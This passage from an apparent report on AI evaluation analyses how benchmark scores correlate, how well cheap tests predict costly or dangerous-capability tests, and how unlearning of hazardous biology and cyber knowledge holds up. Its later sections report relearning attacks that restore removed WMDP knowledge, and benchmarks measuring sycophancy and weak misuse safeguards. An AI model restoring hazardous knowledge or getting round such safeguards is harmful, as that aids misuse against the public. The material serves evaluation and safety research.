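Even the successful small sets took extensive testing to find. Judson and colleagues could identify four sufficient assays only because the EPA and its partners had already run all 16 on 1,811 chemicals. The results of that testing are useful for new chemicals because the next one that imitates oestrogen will almost certainly act through the same receptor.

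## How closely do AI benchmark scores move together, and why?

The small sets of assays that worked in toxicology measured steps of a mechanism that researchers already understood. Nobody has identified a comparable mechanism behind AI models' abilities. Evaluators have thousands of published benchmark scores, though, and models that score high in mathematics usually score high in coding and science too. If a single underlying ability causes this, a cheap test of that ability could predict the results of many expensive tests, including ones not yet run. But other causes could produce the same pattern, and they would make such predictions much less reliable.

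### Correlations between benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated the rank correlation between every pair of benchmarks in a set where any two had at least five models in common. The median was 0.73. Epoch also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". Pairs from the same category had a median correlation of 0.79, and pairs from different categories 0.68. A mathematics test therefore ranks models on coding almost as well as another coding test would. (Epoch's summary counts 17 benchmarks, but its description of the analysis and a shorter version, *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, count 15.)

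Any single correlation in the set can be unreliable. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders, and 14 of those have a correlation of 0.7 or more with any given order. Two unrelated benchmarks with only five models in common would reach 0.7 by chance about one time in nine. The median is steadier because 15 benchmarks make 105 pairs, although many of those pairs share the same models.

Because of these correlations, Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one number for its general capability. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks. It can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper that Google DeepMind funded and helped write.

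Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))), so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch fits these numbers together to the published scores, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The slope controls how fast scores rise with capability around the 50% point. Epoch compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

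| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI separates two models near its difficulty level much better than WeirdML does, but it works only over a narrow range. A model needs 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, compared with 35 on WeirdML. A cheap test with a steep slope can therefore be excellent for one generation of models and nearly useless for the next, because the newer models all score close to 100%.

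Epoch's index has a median rank correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, and the correlations range from 0.46 to 0.96. Some of this correlation arises because Epoch calculates the index from the same benchmarks. The formula also assumes that each model has only one ability, so the index can't be used to test whether models have a second. Researchers usually test for that with principal component analysis.

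### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis starts from a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The variance of a column is the average squared distance of its scores from their mean, so it measures how much the models differ on that benchmark. The analyst usually rescales every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which gives a table with 15 benchmarks a total variance of 15.

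The analyst then finds the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the benchmark scores that varies most between models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise the analyst could increase the variance just by making all the weights larger. The second component is the weighted sum with the most variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and the analyst can continue this way until no variance is left. Dividing a component's variance by the total gives its share of the total variance.

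If all k benchmarks have the same correlation r with one another, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + (k − 1)r) / k. For 15 benchmarks, that share is 75% if r is 0.73 and 7% if the benchmarks are uncorrelated. When the correlations differ from pair to pair, using their average as r gives the lowest share the first component can have.

The first component's share of the variance also depends on the number of benchmarks. With two unrelated benchmarks, the share would still be 50%, because only two components divide the variance. A large share is therefore much stronger evidence that scores move together when it comes from 40 benchmarks than from four.

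### One large component and a weaker second one

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham applied this method to the data behind the index. The first component accounted for about half of the variance. Its largest weights were all positive and fairly similar, ranging from 0.30 for the science questions of GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. A model's value on this component is therefore close to a plain average of its benchmark results, and the component is one version of the general capability factor.

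The second component was only slightly larger than random data of the same shape would produce. It had positive weights on agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weights on vision and very hard mathematics. Burnham could not interpret this combination until a colleague pointed out that it distinguished Claude models from others. The five models with the highest values were all Anthropic's, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's. Burnham thinks this matches Anthropic's apparent priorities, since the company has concentrated on coding agents.

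Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, compiled a larger table of scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23.3% of its cells were filled, so they looked for smaller tables within it in which every model had a score on every benchmark.

| Benchmarks | Models | Share of the first component | Share of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90% | 98% |
| 7 | 11 | 78% | 91% |
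| 10 | 7 | 87% | 95% |
| 13 | 6 | 90% | 96% |

They also hid some of the known scores and tried to predict them from the rest. Predictions were most accurate with two components and got worse with more, so their score predictor, BenchPress, uses two.

Their first component again measures general strength, and all 133 benchmarks count towards it in the same direction. The second separates long-context and coding tests from competition mathematics and tests of web-searching agents. As in Burnham's analysis, Claude models score high on this component, taking four of the top five places, and mathematics is at the opposite end. But the tests of web-searching agents are also at that end, whereas Burnham found Claude models strong on agent tasks. The general component is much the same across these analyses, but the second depends a good deal on which scores the researchers collected.

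### Why the shares differ

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people. Those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single general intelligence to explain it. Two early studies applied his methods to language models. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reports an average correlation of 0.56 between 27 tasks across 29 models. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports 0.73 between 12 tests across 591 models. Correlations between mental tests in people usually average 0.45 to 0.50.

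Later analyses have used other models and benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers ten widely used benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) uses five, which cover general knowledge, science, programming and two levels of mathematics.

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share of the largest factor | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
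| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% | three related factors |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | those created since 2023 | about 50% | principal components, gaps filled in |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | one general factor and one narrower one |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | a single factor |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 6 to 42 | 4 to 13 | 78% to 90% | principal components, complete data only |
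| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | principal components, complete data only |

Much of the difference comes from the choice of benchmarks. Nine of the 12 tests that Ilić and Gignac used are parts of MMLU, the general-knowledge quiz, and three of those correlate at 0.98 or more with one another. They acknowledge that such similar tests may have inflated the general factor. Burnham's data are more varied and include video questions and tasks on a computer desktop, which is probably why a single component accounts for less of the variation.

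The correlations also depend on which models are included. Krakauer's 19 models range from Llama 2 70B Chat, released in July 2023, to the far stronger o1-preview and DeepSeek R1. This wide range raises every correlation, because the weakest models do badly on all the benchmarks and the strongest do well.

Burnham estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. A good estimate makes a model look more like its neighbours than it may really be, and a bad one adds noise, so the estimates could raise or lower the first component's share of the variance. Using only complete data avoids this problem but leaves very small tables. A table of six models and 13 benchmarks has at most five components, so the first would account for at least 20% of the variance even if the benchmarks were unrelated. The benchmarks with complete data are also the ones most developers choose to report,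 and may well be the ones they focus on most in training.

Finally, the statistical methods divide the variance differently. Principal component analysis has to account for all of it, including quirks of single benchmarks such as an unusual answer format. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that factor analysis, which the two early studies used, treats these quirks as error. Ilić and Gignac also assigned some of the shared variance to a second factor for knowledge and reading. By the formula above, their average correlation of 0.73 means that a first principal component would have explained at least 75% of the variance, compared with the 66% they report for the general factor.

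In Burnell et al.'s study, the average correlation between the 27 tasks was 0.56, which by the same calculation implies that the first principal component explains at least 58% of the variance. Burnell et al. concluded that the capabilities of language models "are not monolithic", because three factors (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning) together explained 82% of the variance, but those factors largely divide up variance that the tasks share. The three-factor model also fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where researchers normally want at least 0.95.

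### One ability, or many that improve together

Burnham offers two possible reasons for the large first component. In what he calls the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated. A developer can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and a developer has to work on each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for the work on all of them.

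Past scores cannot settle this question. Suppose a developer releases three models and evaluators test each one on mathematics and coding, but nobody has trained or tested the models on a third skill, such as finding the fault in a rare laboratory instrument.

| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Coding | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| Third skill, if one ability drives everything | 20 | 40 | 60 |
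| Third skill, if each skill needs its own training | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The mathematics and coding scores are the same in both worlds. They are perfectly correlated, and one component explains all the variance. An evaluator who assumes a single ability would predict 60 for the third model's untested skill, which would be right in the deep world but 40 points too high in the contingent one. The prediction could just as easily be too low. If a developer trained the next model heavily on only the third skill, the mathematics and coding scores would not show the increase.

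Psychologists have had a similar dispute for more than a century. As Krakauer recounts, Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that test scores could be correlated without a general intelligence if each test drew on many small abilities and different tests shared some of them. A general factor can therefore be a useful summary of the scores without causing anything. Krakauer adds that developers train language models on much the same internet text, which could also make their abilities rise together.

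Some evidence supports a common cause. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and a model's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Making a model larger seems to help with most skills, even though it doesn't target any particular one. Burnham also recalls that early language models, which only learned to predict the next word of web text, overtook systems built for single language tasks.

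Other evidence suggests that specific training matters. In Burnell and colleagues' data, models trained to follow users' requests (instruction tuning) tended to be better at reasoning (correlation 0.44) but worse at predicting text (−0.50). Burnham counts the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He sees somewhat stronger evidence in the large sums developers spend on training data for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if improvement in one area carried over to all the others. He notes, however, that the specialised training might itself carry over well.

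Zhang et al. ran the most direct experiment in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025). They gave 61 models the same extra training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them on it. This removes the advantage of a model whose developer had already trained it on similar tasks. Average agreement between the benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76 on Kendall's tau, another measure of rank correlation. This means that two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better 76% of the time before the extra training and 88% of the time after it. A single component was then enough to describe almost all of the scores.

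This result suggests that both of Burnham's explanations are partly true. Models differ in how well they can learn a task, which seems to be largely a single ability. They also differ in what their developers have already taught them, which is specific to each task. An ordinary test measures both together. A cheap test of general ability may therefore predict what a model could do after being trained for a task better than it predicts what the model can do at release.

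Burnham proposes another way to tell the two worlds apart, which is to test models on something unusual that they have not seen in training and check whether the results follow the general component. Outsiders would find this hard because they don't know what the training data contain. He also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, so the well-known ones may not be a fair sample of possible tasks.

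A single scale fits even less well once people take the same tests. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, points out that most people find ARC-AGI puzzles easy and do no better than chance on GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single number can rank people and models correctly on both tests. The lab used four numbers instead: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge, agent skills and an ability tied to older question-answering tests. This version predicted left-out scores much better, probably in part because the data included people. But the published scores are too sparse to show how many abilities there are. Only 6% of the table contained scores, and repeated runs found different sets of abilities until the researchers added assumptions, such as that each new model in a family usually improves on the last.

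### Comparing models of similar strength

All the correlations so far depend on how different the models are. Epoch cites as an example METR's Time Horizons, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. Its scores run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench has scores only for models released since December 2024, so it has fewer easy comparisons. Correlations fall when the models are more alike, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

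Suppose scores on a cheap test and a costly one have a correlation of 0.90 across all models, and both have a variance of 1. The best prediction of a model's score on the costly test is then 0.9 times its score on the cheap one. These predictions have a variance of 0.9² = 0.81, and the remaining 0.19 of the variance in scores on the costly test is prediction error.

Now suppose an evaluator compares only models whose scores on the cheap evaluation are half as spread out. The variance of the predictions falls to a quarter, or 0.2025, while the error variance stays at 0.19. The squared correlation is the variance of the predictions divided by the total variance, so the correlation is now √(0.2025 / 0.3925) = 0.72. For any correlation r and any fraction u of the original spread, the new correlation is ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

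| Spread of cheap scores | Predicted variance | Error variance | Correlation | Pairs of models in the same order on both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 86% |
| Half | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 76% |
| Quarter | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 65% |

The last column assumes scores follow a bell curve. Guessing would get 50% of the pairs right, so at a quarter of the spread the cheap test helps only modestly in telling which of two models is better. If Epoch's median correlation of 0.73 fell in the same way, it would be about 0.47 at half the spread and 0.26 at a quarter.

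Frontier models, the most capable at any given time, differ little in capability. They come out within months of one another, and their developers use similar methods. A correlation across six years of models is therefore weak evidence of whether a cheap test can rank this year's best. The relevant correlation is the one among recent models of similar capability, and there may be too few of those models to estimate it well.

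Krakauer's figures for separate periods show how hard such estimates are to interpret. On four benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 80% for the next six months and 64% for the period after that, when developers introduced models that reason step by step. Krakauer suggests that models had begun to specialise. But the last figure comes from only four models, and by then some benchmarks were so easy for the best models that scores hardly differed. Range restriction may also have contributed.

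The correlation among frontier models can be low even if the cheap test is as accurate as before, because these models differ less from one another. If scores on the costly test in the example have a standard deviation of 20 points across all models, the typical prediction error is 8.7 points in every row of the table. At a quarter of the spread, the predicted scores have a standard deviation of only 4.5 points, so the error is about twice as large as the differences an evaluator is trying to detect.

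An error of 8.7 points can still be small enough to judge whether some models cross a threshold. If the errors follow a bell curve, a model predicted to score 30 points below the threshold has less than a one in a thousand chance of scoring above it, while a model predicted to score five points below has about a 28% chance.

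## Does the prediction hold for a model unlike those seen before?

A method that predicts AI models' scores may fail on a model unlike those used to validate it. A new model can be unlike them because it is stronger than any of them or because its developer trained it differently.

### Fifty questions from a benchmark

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested how well benchmark predictions hold for new models stronger than the calibration models. On 19 benchmarks, each with complete results for at least 84 models, they compared 11 methods of predicting a new model's score on the whole benchmark from its answers to 50 of the questions. The methods could also use the calibration models' answers to every question. They measured error as the average absolute difference between the predicted and true scores, in percentage points.

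The simplest method draws 50 questions at random and reports the share that the model got right. This plain average needs no calibration models. If a model's true accuracy is p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p) / 50), or 6.1 points when p is 75%. The average absolute error is about 0.8 times that, or 4.9 points, close to the 4.8 that Zhang and his co-authors measured.

Another method also draws 50 questions at random but then fits a regression to the calibration models' results, weighting each question so that the answers best predict the full score. With calibration models and new models drawn at random from the same pool, this cut the error by an average of 37%, to 2.9 points. Trying 10,000 random sets of questions and keeping the most promising one lowered the error only slightly further, to 2.7 points. Methods that pick the most informative questions did no better than the simple regression.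 Most of the gain therefore comes from learning how the answers relate to the full score, and the choice of questions matters little.

The researchers then ranked the models on each benchmark, used the weakest half for calibration and predicted the scores of the strongest 30%.

| Method | Error, similar models, 50 questions | Error, stronger models, 50 questions | Error, stronger models, 200 questions |
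|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 samples | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Statistical model of question difficulty (GP-IRT) | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| The researchers' corrected average (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The regression's error was now about three times that of the plain average. Of the ten methods that use calibration models, only AIPW still had a lower average error than the plain average.

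### Why the regression fails on stronger models

Zhang and colleagues point out that machine-learning methods often do badly outside the range of their training data. As a simplified example of how this can happen, suppose the calibration models' true scores average 45 with a standard deviation of 10, and a sample of 50 questions has a standard error of 7. A high score on the sample is partly luck, so the best prediction keeps only 10² / (10² + 7²) = 67% of its distance from the average. A new model that scores 85 on the sample gets a prediction of 45 + 0.67 × 40 = 72. This adjustment improves predictions for ordinary models, but if the new model's true score is also 85, the prediction is 13 points too low.

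Luck cannot be the whole explanation, however. With 200 questions, the standard error would halve and the prediction in the example would be about 4 points too low, but the measured error fell only from 13.6 to 11.1 points. The regression probably also gives weight to questions that separate weak models from one another, and those questions may be of little use for measuring strong ones. If every calibration model gets a question wrong, the regression gives that question no weight, even if it would be the best test of a stronger model.

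### A measure of similarity

Models can also differ in which questions they get right. To measure this, the researchers compared how often two models are both right or both wrong on a question with how often this would happen by chance. If the models' accuracies are p and q and their errors are independent, they should agree on a share e = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) of the questions. If they actually agree on a share o, their similarity is (o − e) / (1 − e). A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that they succeed and fail on the same questions. A new model's overall similarity is the average of its similarities to all the calibration models.

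For example, models with accuracies of 80% and 60% would agree on 56% of questions by chance. If they agree on 78%, their similarity is (0.78 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.5. Models with accuracies of 90% and 40% can agree on at most half the questions, so their similarity cannot exceed 0.14. A much stronger model therefore always counts as dissimilar on this measure, even if it correctly answers every question that the weaker ones do.

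For almost every method except the plain average, predictions tended to be worse for models less similar to those seen before. With the simple regression, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks. A correlation of that size is fairly weak, so an evaluator can use low similarity as a warning but not to predict how large the error will be.

### Correcting the plain average

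AIPW stands for augmented inverse propensity weighting. It starts from the plain average and uses the calibration models only to correct for a sample that happens to be too easy or too hard. For each new model, it fits a regression to the 50 known answers. This regression predicts whether the new model will get a question right from which calibration models did, and AIPW applies it to the rest of the benchmark. With n questions in the sample and N in the benchmark, the estimate is:

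average on the sample + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction for the other questions − average prediction for the sample)

Suppose a model answers 50 questions from a benchmark of 1,000 and gets 70% right. The regression predicts 70% on those 50 questions but 66% on the other 950, which suggests that the sample was slightly easy. The AIPW estimate is then 70 + 0.95 × (66 − 70) = 66.2%. AIPW remains usable for stronger models because, if the calibration models' results don't help predict the new model's, the two average predictions will be about the same and the estimate will stay close to the new model's average on the sample.

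The gains are modest. With 50 questions, AIPW reduced the plain average's error by 30% for similar models and 13% for stronger ones, where it did better on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. With 200 questions, the gain for stronger models was only 2%. Doubling the number of questions helped more for stronger models, where the plain average with 100 questions had an error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 for AIPW with 50. For similar models, the regression with 50 questions had an error of 2.9 points and the plain average with 100 had 3.3, so Zhang and colleagues' own averages don't support their conclusion that doubling the sample beats every method there too.

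A random sample of tasks is therefore a fairly safe way to shorten a long benchmark for any new model. It saves less than predicting the results from other tests would, because the evaluator still has to run some of the costly tasks.

### Predicting later models from earlier ones

BenchPress, the score predictor by Zeng and Papailiopoulos, fills gaps in a table of scores without needing any answers from the benchmark it predicts. They tested it on 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1. For each one, they trained BenchPress only on the 23 to 59 models released earlier. They then revealed a few of the new model's scores, chosen at random, and predicted the rest.

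The median error was 9.2 points with one revealed score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These figures are too low, because each revealed score counts as a prediction with zero error. Grok 3 Beta has only 21 scores. With ten revealed, its median error is the smallest error among the 11 scores that were actually predicted, so its reported error of 0.5 points means very little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 79 scores, and its reported error with ten revealed was 5.7 points.

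The result with five scores is more reliable. The typical model in the test has 34 scores, so the zeros make up 15% of its errors, and the reported median of 4.8 points is at about the 41st percentile of the real errors. The true median is therefore somewhat higher. The zeros matter least for the three models with more than 60 scores, whose errors were 4.7, 5.3 and 7.0 points.

### Whether the two results conflict

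The two tests differ in several ways, which may explain why the error on new models was about five points in one and the regression failed in the other.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Zeng and Papailiopoulos |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the prediction | 50 questions from the same benchmark | scores on other benchmarks |
| New models | stronger than every calibration model | released later, but not always stronger |
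| Reported error | mean | median, with revealed scores counted as zero |

The most important difference is probably in the new models. The 27 models include GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 nano, small models weaker than others already in the table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that predicting a truly stronger model's scores from weaker models alone is outside BenchPress's scope. For that, they recommend observational scaling laws, which fit a trend between general capability and the score of interest.

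The choice of mean or median also affects the reported error. If seven predictions are off by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 30 points, the median error is 4 and the mean is 7.3. The median shows how good a typical prediction is, but it is less suitable for a safety decision, because the model with the 30-point error could be the hazardous one.

The two papers agree that predictions are more reliable for a model similar to those seen before. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid every model whose scores correlated at 0.95 or higher with those of the model they were predicting, the predictions got worse. They note that this matches the earlier finding.

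### When to trust a predicted score

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 factors that might affect the error and found clear evidence for eight. Predictions were more accurate with a closely matching model, more of the new model's own scores and more recent calibration models. Reasoning models and high-scoring models were easier to predict, as were benchmarks with many known scores, little spread between models and at least one other closely correlated benchmark. Hiding other models from the same developer, or other benchmarks on the same topic, made no clear difference.

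These findings are discouraging for the most expensive dangerous-capability tests. An uplift trial run on only a few models yields few scores, too few to reliably establish which other tests correlate with it.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also trained a small neural network to estimate the error in each prediction. The 20% of predictions it rated most reliable had a median error of 1.8 points, compared with 4.6 for all predictions. But the ranges that contained the true score 90% of the time were about 27 points wide. If a capability threshold is at 50, a predicted score of 40 has a range from roughly 26 to 54, so the model could be over the threshold. The whole range is below the threshold only for predictions under about 36. The 90% figure comes from hiding scores at random within the existing table, so it may not hold for a model unlike those in the table.

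### Training for one task

A model can also be unlike the others without being stronger, if its developer has trained it heavily on one kind of task.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* shows how much differences in training affect model rankings. Giving 61 models equal training for each benchmark before testing them brought the rankings closer together for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. One of the largest changes was on NQ-Open, a test of factual questions. Its average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74 on Kendall's tau, which means that the share of model pairs in the same order rose from 62% to 87%. Most of the original disagreement, which had made NQ-Open look like a test of an unrelated ability, came from differences in how well earlier training had prepared each model.

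The experiment is also relevant to OpenAI's proposal to compare models by perplexity. The researchers measured perplexity on text from 2025, which none of the models could have seen in training. Rankings by perplexity agreed only moderately with rankings on the benchmarks before the extra training (0.48), and more closely after it (0.74). Perplexity before the extra training predicted benchmark results after it well (0.78) for base models, which have only learned to predict text, but much less well (0.51) for models with instruction tuning, which nearly all chatbots have.

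These results may not carry over fully to frontier models. The largest model in the experiment had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers also left out six benchmarks where the extra training gave odd results, such as no improvement for more than a fifth of the models. Leaving these out may have made the remaining rankings look more consistent. Outsiders often cannot repeat the procedure on commercial models because some developers don't allow the necessary training.

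### Removing hazardous knowledge

Developers can also break the link deliberately through unlearning, which means changing a model so that it loses, or at least stops showing, chosen knowledge. Researchers often measure the result with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and use MMLU to check that the model has kept its general knowledge.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) presents a method that alters a model's internal signals while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. On Zephyr-7B, the method lowered the score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.10% to 26.47%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The MMLU score fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. An evaluator using MMLU to predict the cybersecurity score would have expected almost no change, and the prediction would have been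 about 16 points too high.

That mistake would only lead to running the full set of tests unnecessarily. But it also means a model can look similar to the calibration models on general questions and be very different on hazardous ones, so a similarity check on a general test would not reveal that difference.

Evidence about what unlearning does inside a model supports the same conclusion. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) examined 12 unlearning methods on four models and found that methods with similar effects on test scores could change the models in very different ways. RMU, a widely used method, raised Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity roughly 10,000-fold on hazardous text and about 100-fold on harmless text from the same fields, but did not change it on general Wikipedia text. A test of general ability could easily miss both increases.

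### Restoring the knowledge

A more dangerous mistake is possible if someone later trains the knowledge back into the model. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested this on Zephyr-7B after a standard unlearning method, NPO, had reduced its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to 26%. Three rounds of training on samples of the removed material raised the accuracy to 51%, and increasing the number of samples to 60 raised it to 63%. The paper's own unlearning method kept the accuracy at 26% after three rounds, but its developers ran the test themselves and tried only one kind of attack.

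*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) gives reason to be cautious about such claims. The researchers applied several well-known unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained the resulting models on 1,020 WMDP biology questions and tested them on 255 others. None of the methods prevented the model from relearning the material once the researchers had tried enough training settings. Some of this may have been new learning, since they let the training continue until accuracy passed 60% and the original model had scored only 51%, but the difference hardly matters to someone who wants to misuse the model.

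Ordinary further training seems to reverse less of the unlearning. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), unlearned models trained on unrelated Wikipedia text still scored well below the original model on both biology and cybersecurity. But Ataee and Triantafillou cite other work in which harmless data were enough to restore the knowledge.

Even a direct test of hazardous knowledge cannot show how easily someone could restore that knowledge after it has been removed. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compared models that had nearly identical hazard scores after unlearning by two methods. After the same retraining, the models unlearned by one method consistently recovered less than those unlearned by the other. Developers who publish a model's weights can no longer control who retrains it, so evaluators need to retrain the model themselves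 to learn how it scores afterward.

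## Do dangerous-capability tests follow general ability, and one another?

Most of the benchmarks in the correlation studies above measure useful skills, such as mathematics and coding, but evaluators want to know about dangerous ones. If dangerous-capability results follow general ability, an ordinary benchmark could predict them. If they follow one another, a biology test would also give a good idea of how a model would do on a cyberattack test. There is less evidence on these two questions than on ordinary benchmarks, and most of it concerns what models know about dangerous subjects, which is easier to test than what they can do.

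### A score for general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made an early, broad comparison in *Safetywashing*. They suspected that many benchmarks presented as safety tests mostly measured how capable a model was. If so, a developer could train a larger model, report its higher "safety" score and claim progress on safety, the practice the title refers to.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, language and mathematics. The first principal component of these scores, one version of the general capability factor, accounted for 71% of the variance. They used each model's value on this component as its capabilities score. Among the examples they list, these scores range from −7.6 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.9 for Mixtral 8x22B. They then tested the same models on safety benchmarks, reversing the scale where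 necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model, and calculated each benchmark's rank correlation with the capabilities score. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. The researchers counted correlations below 0.40 as low.

| What the benchmark measures | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
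| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Fair decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Safeguards that hold against misuse | three tests | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Restraint in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −0.67 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks closely followed general ability. A benchmark's subject was a poor guide to whether its scores would. For example, scores on one test of social bias had a correlation of −0.37 with general ability when the text lacked the information needed to answer the question. The correlation was 0.77 in the version that included this information, because that version is an ordinary reading exercise.

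Even two formulas for the same property can give very different results. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. One measure of this, the root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy, while another, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96. They differ because the Brier score adds a second term to the calibration error, which is p(1 − p) for a model that is right with probability p. A perfectly calibrated model that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time gets 0.09, while one that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time gets 0.24. Lower scores are better, so the more accurate model does better even though both are perfectly calibrated.

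Ren and colleagues concluded that researchers should measure each new safety benchmark's correlation with general ability rather than guess it from arguments about what the benchmark is meant to capture. They also recommended measuring it again as training methods change.

### Knowledge of dangerous subjects

The same study included WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Its three parts had some of the strongest correlations with general ability, at 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. (The published figures are negative because the researchers counted higher accuracy as less safe.) The correlations with computing power used in training were about as strong, at 0.91, 0.83 and 0.86.

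A high correlation is a warning for designers of safety benchmarks but good news for an evaluator who wants a cheap substitute. These figures are higher than the average correlation between two capability benchmarks, so an evaluator could have ranked the 26 models fairly well on hazardous knowledge without asking them any hazardous questions.

The figures also put a lower limit on how closely the three subjects correlate with one another. If two tests have correlations a and b with a third, their correlation with each other must be at least ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)). If general ability is the only thing the two tests have in common, their correlation will be about ab.

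| Pair of subjects | Lowest possible correlation | If only general ability links them |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and cybersecurity | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Biology and chemistry | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Chemistry and cybersecurity | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The true values could well be higher than those in the last column, since all three parts use the same question format. A model's rank on one dangerous subject therefore predicted its rank on the others at least moderately well.

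However, these models varied widely in strength, which raises every correlation. By the formula for range restriction given earlier, a correlation of 0.86 would fall to about 0.64 among models half as spread out in general ability, and to about 0.39 among models a quarter as spread out. The spread among the best models of any one year is probably closer to a quarter. The results also date from before developers commonly trained models to reason step by step, and they only compare quizzes with other quizzes.

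### Twelve commercial models

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested newer models and measured more than knowledge. Their 12 commercial models came from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Kimi families, with release dates from March 2023 to August 2026. In biology and chemistry, they gave each model three scores:

- **Knowledge** is the model's result on 3,773 four-choice questions, adjusted for how hard the questions are.
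- **Resistance** is how well the model, as the company offers it to customers, withholds hazardous help across 298 scenarios.
- **Severity** is how complete and usable the model's answers are in the cases where it does answer a set of 200 sensitive technical questions.

An AI model, GPT-4o-mini, marked resistance and severity on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Pair of scores | Rank correlation | 95% confidence interval |
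|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and resistance | 0.56 | 0.02 to 0.88 |
| Knowledge and severity | 0.47 | −0.22 to 0.85 |
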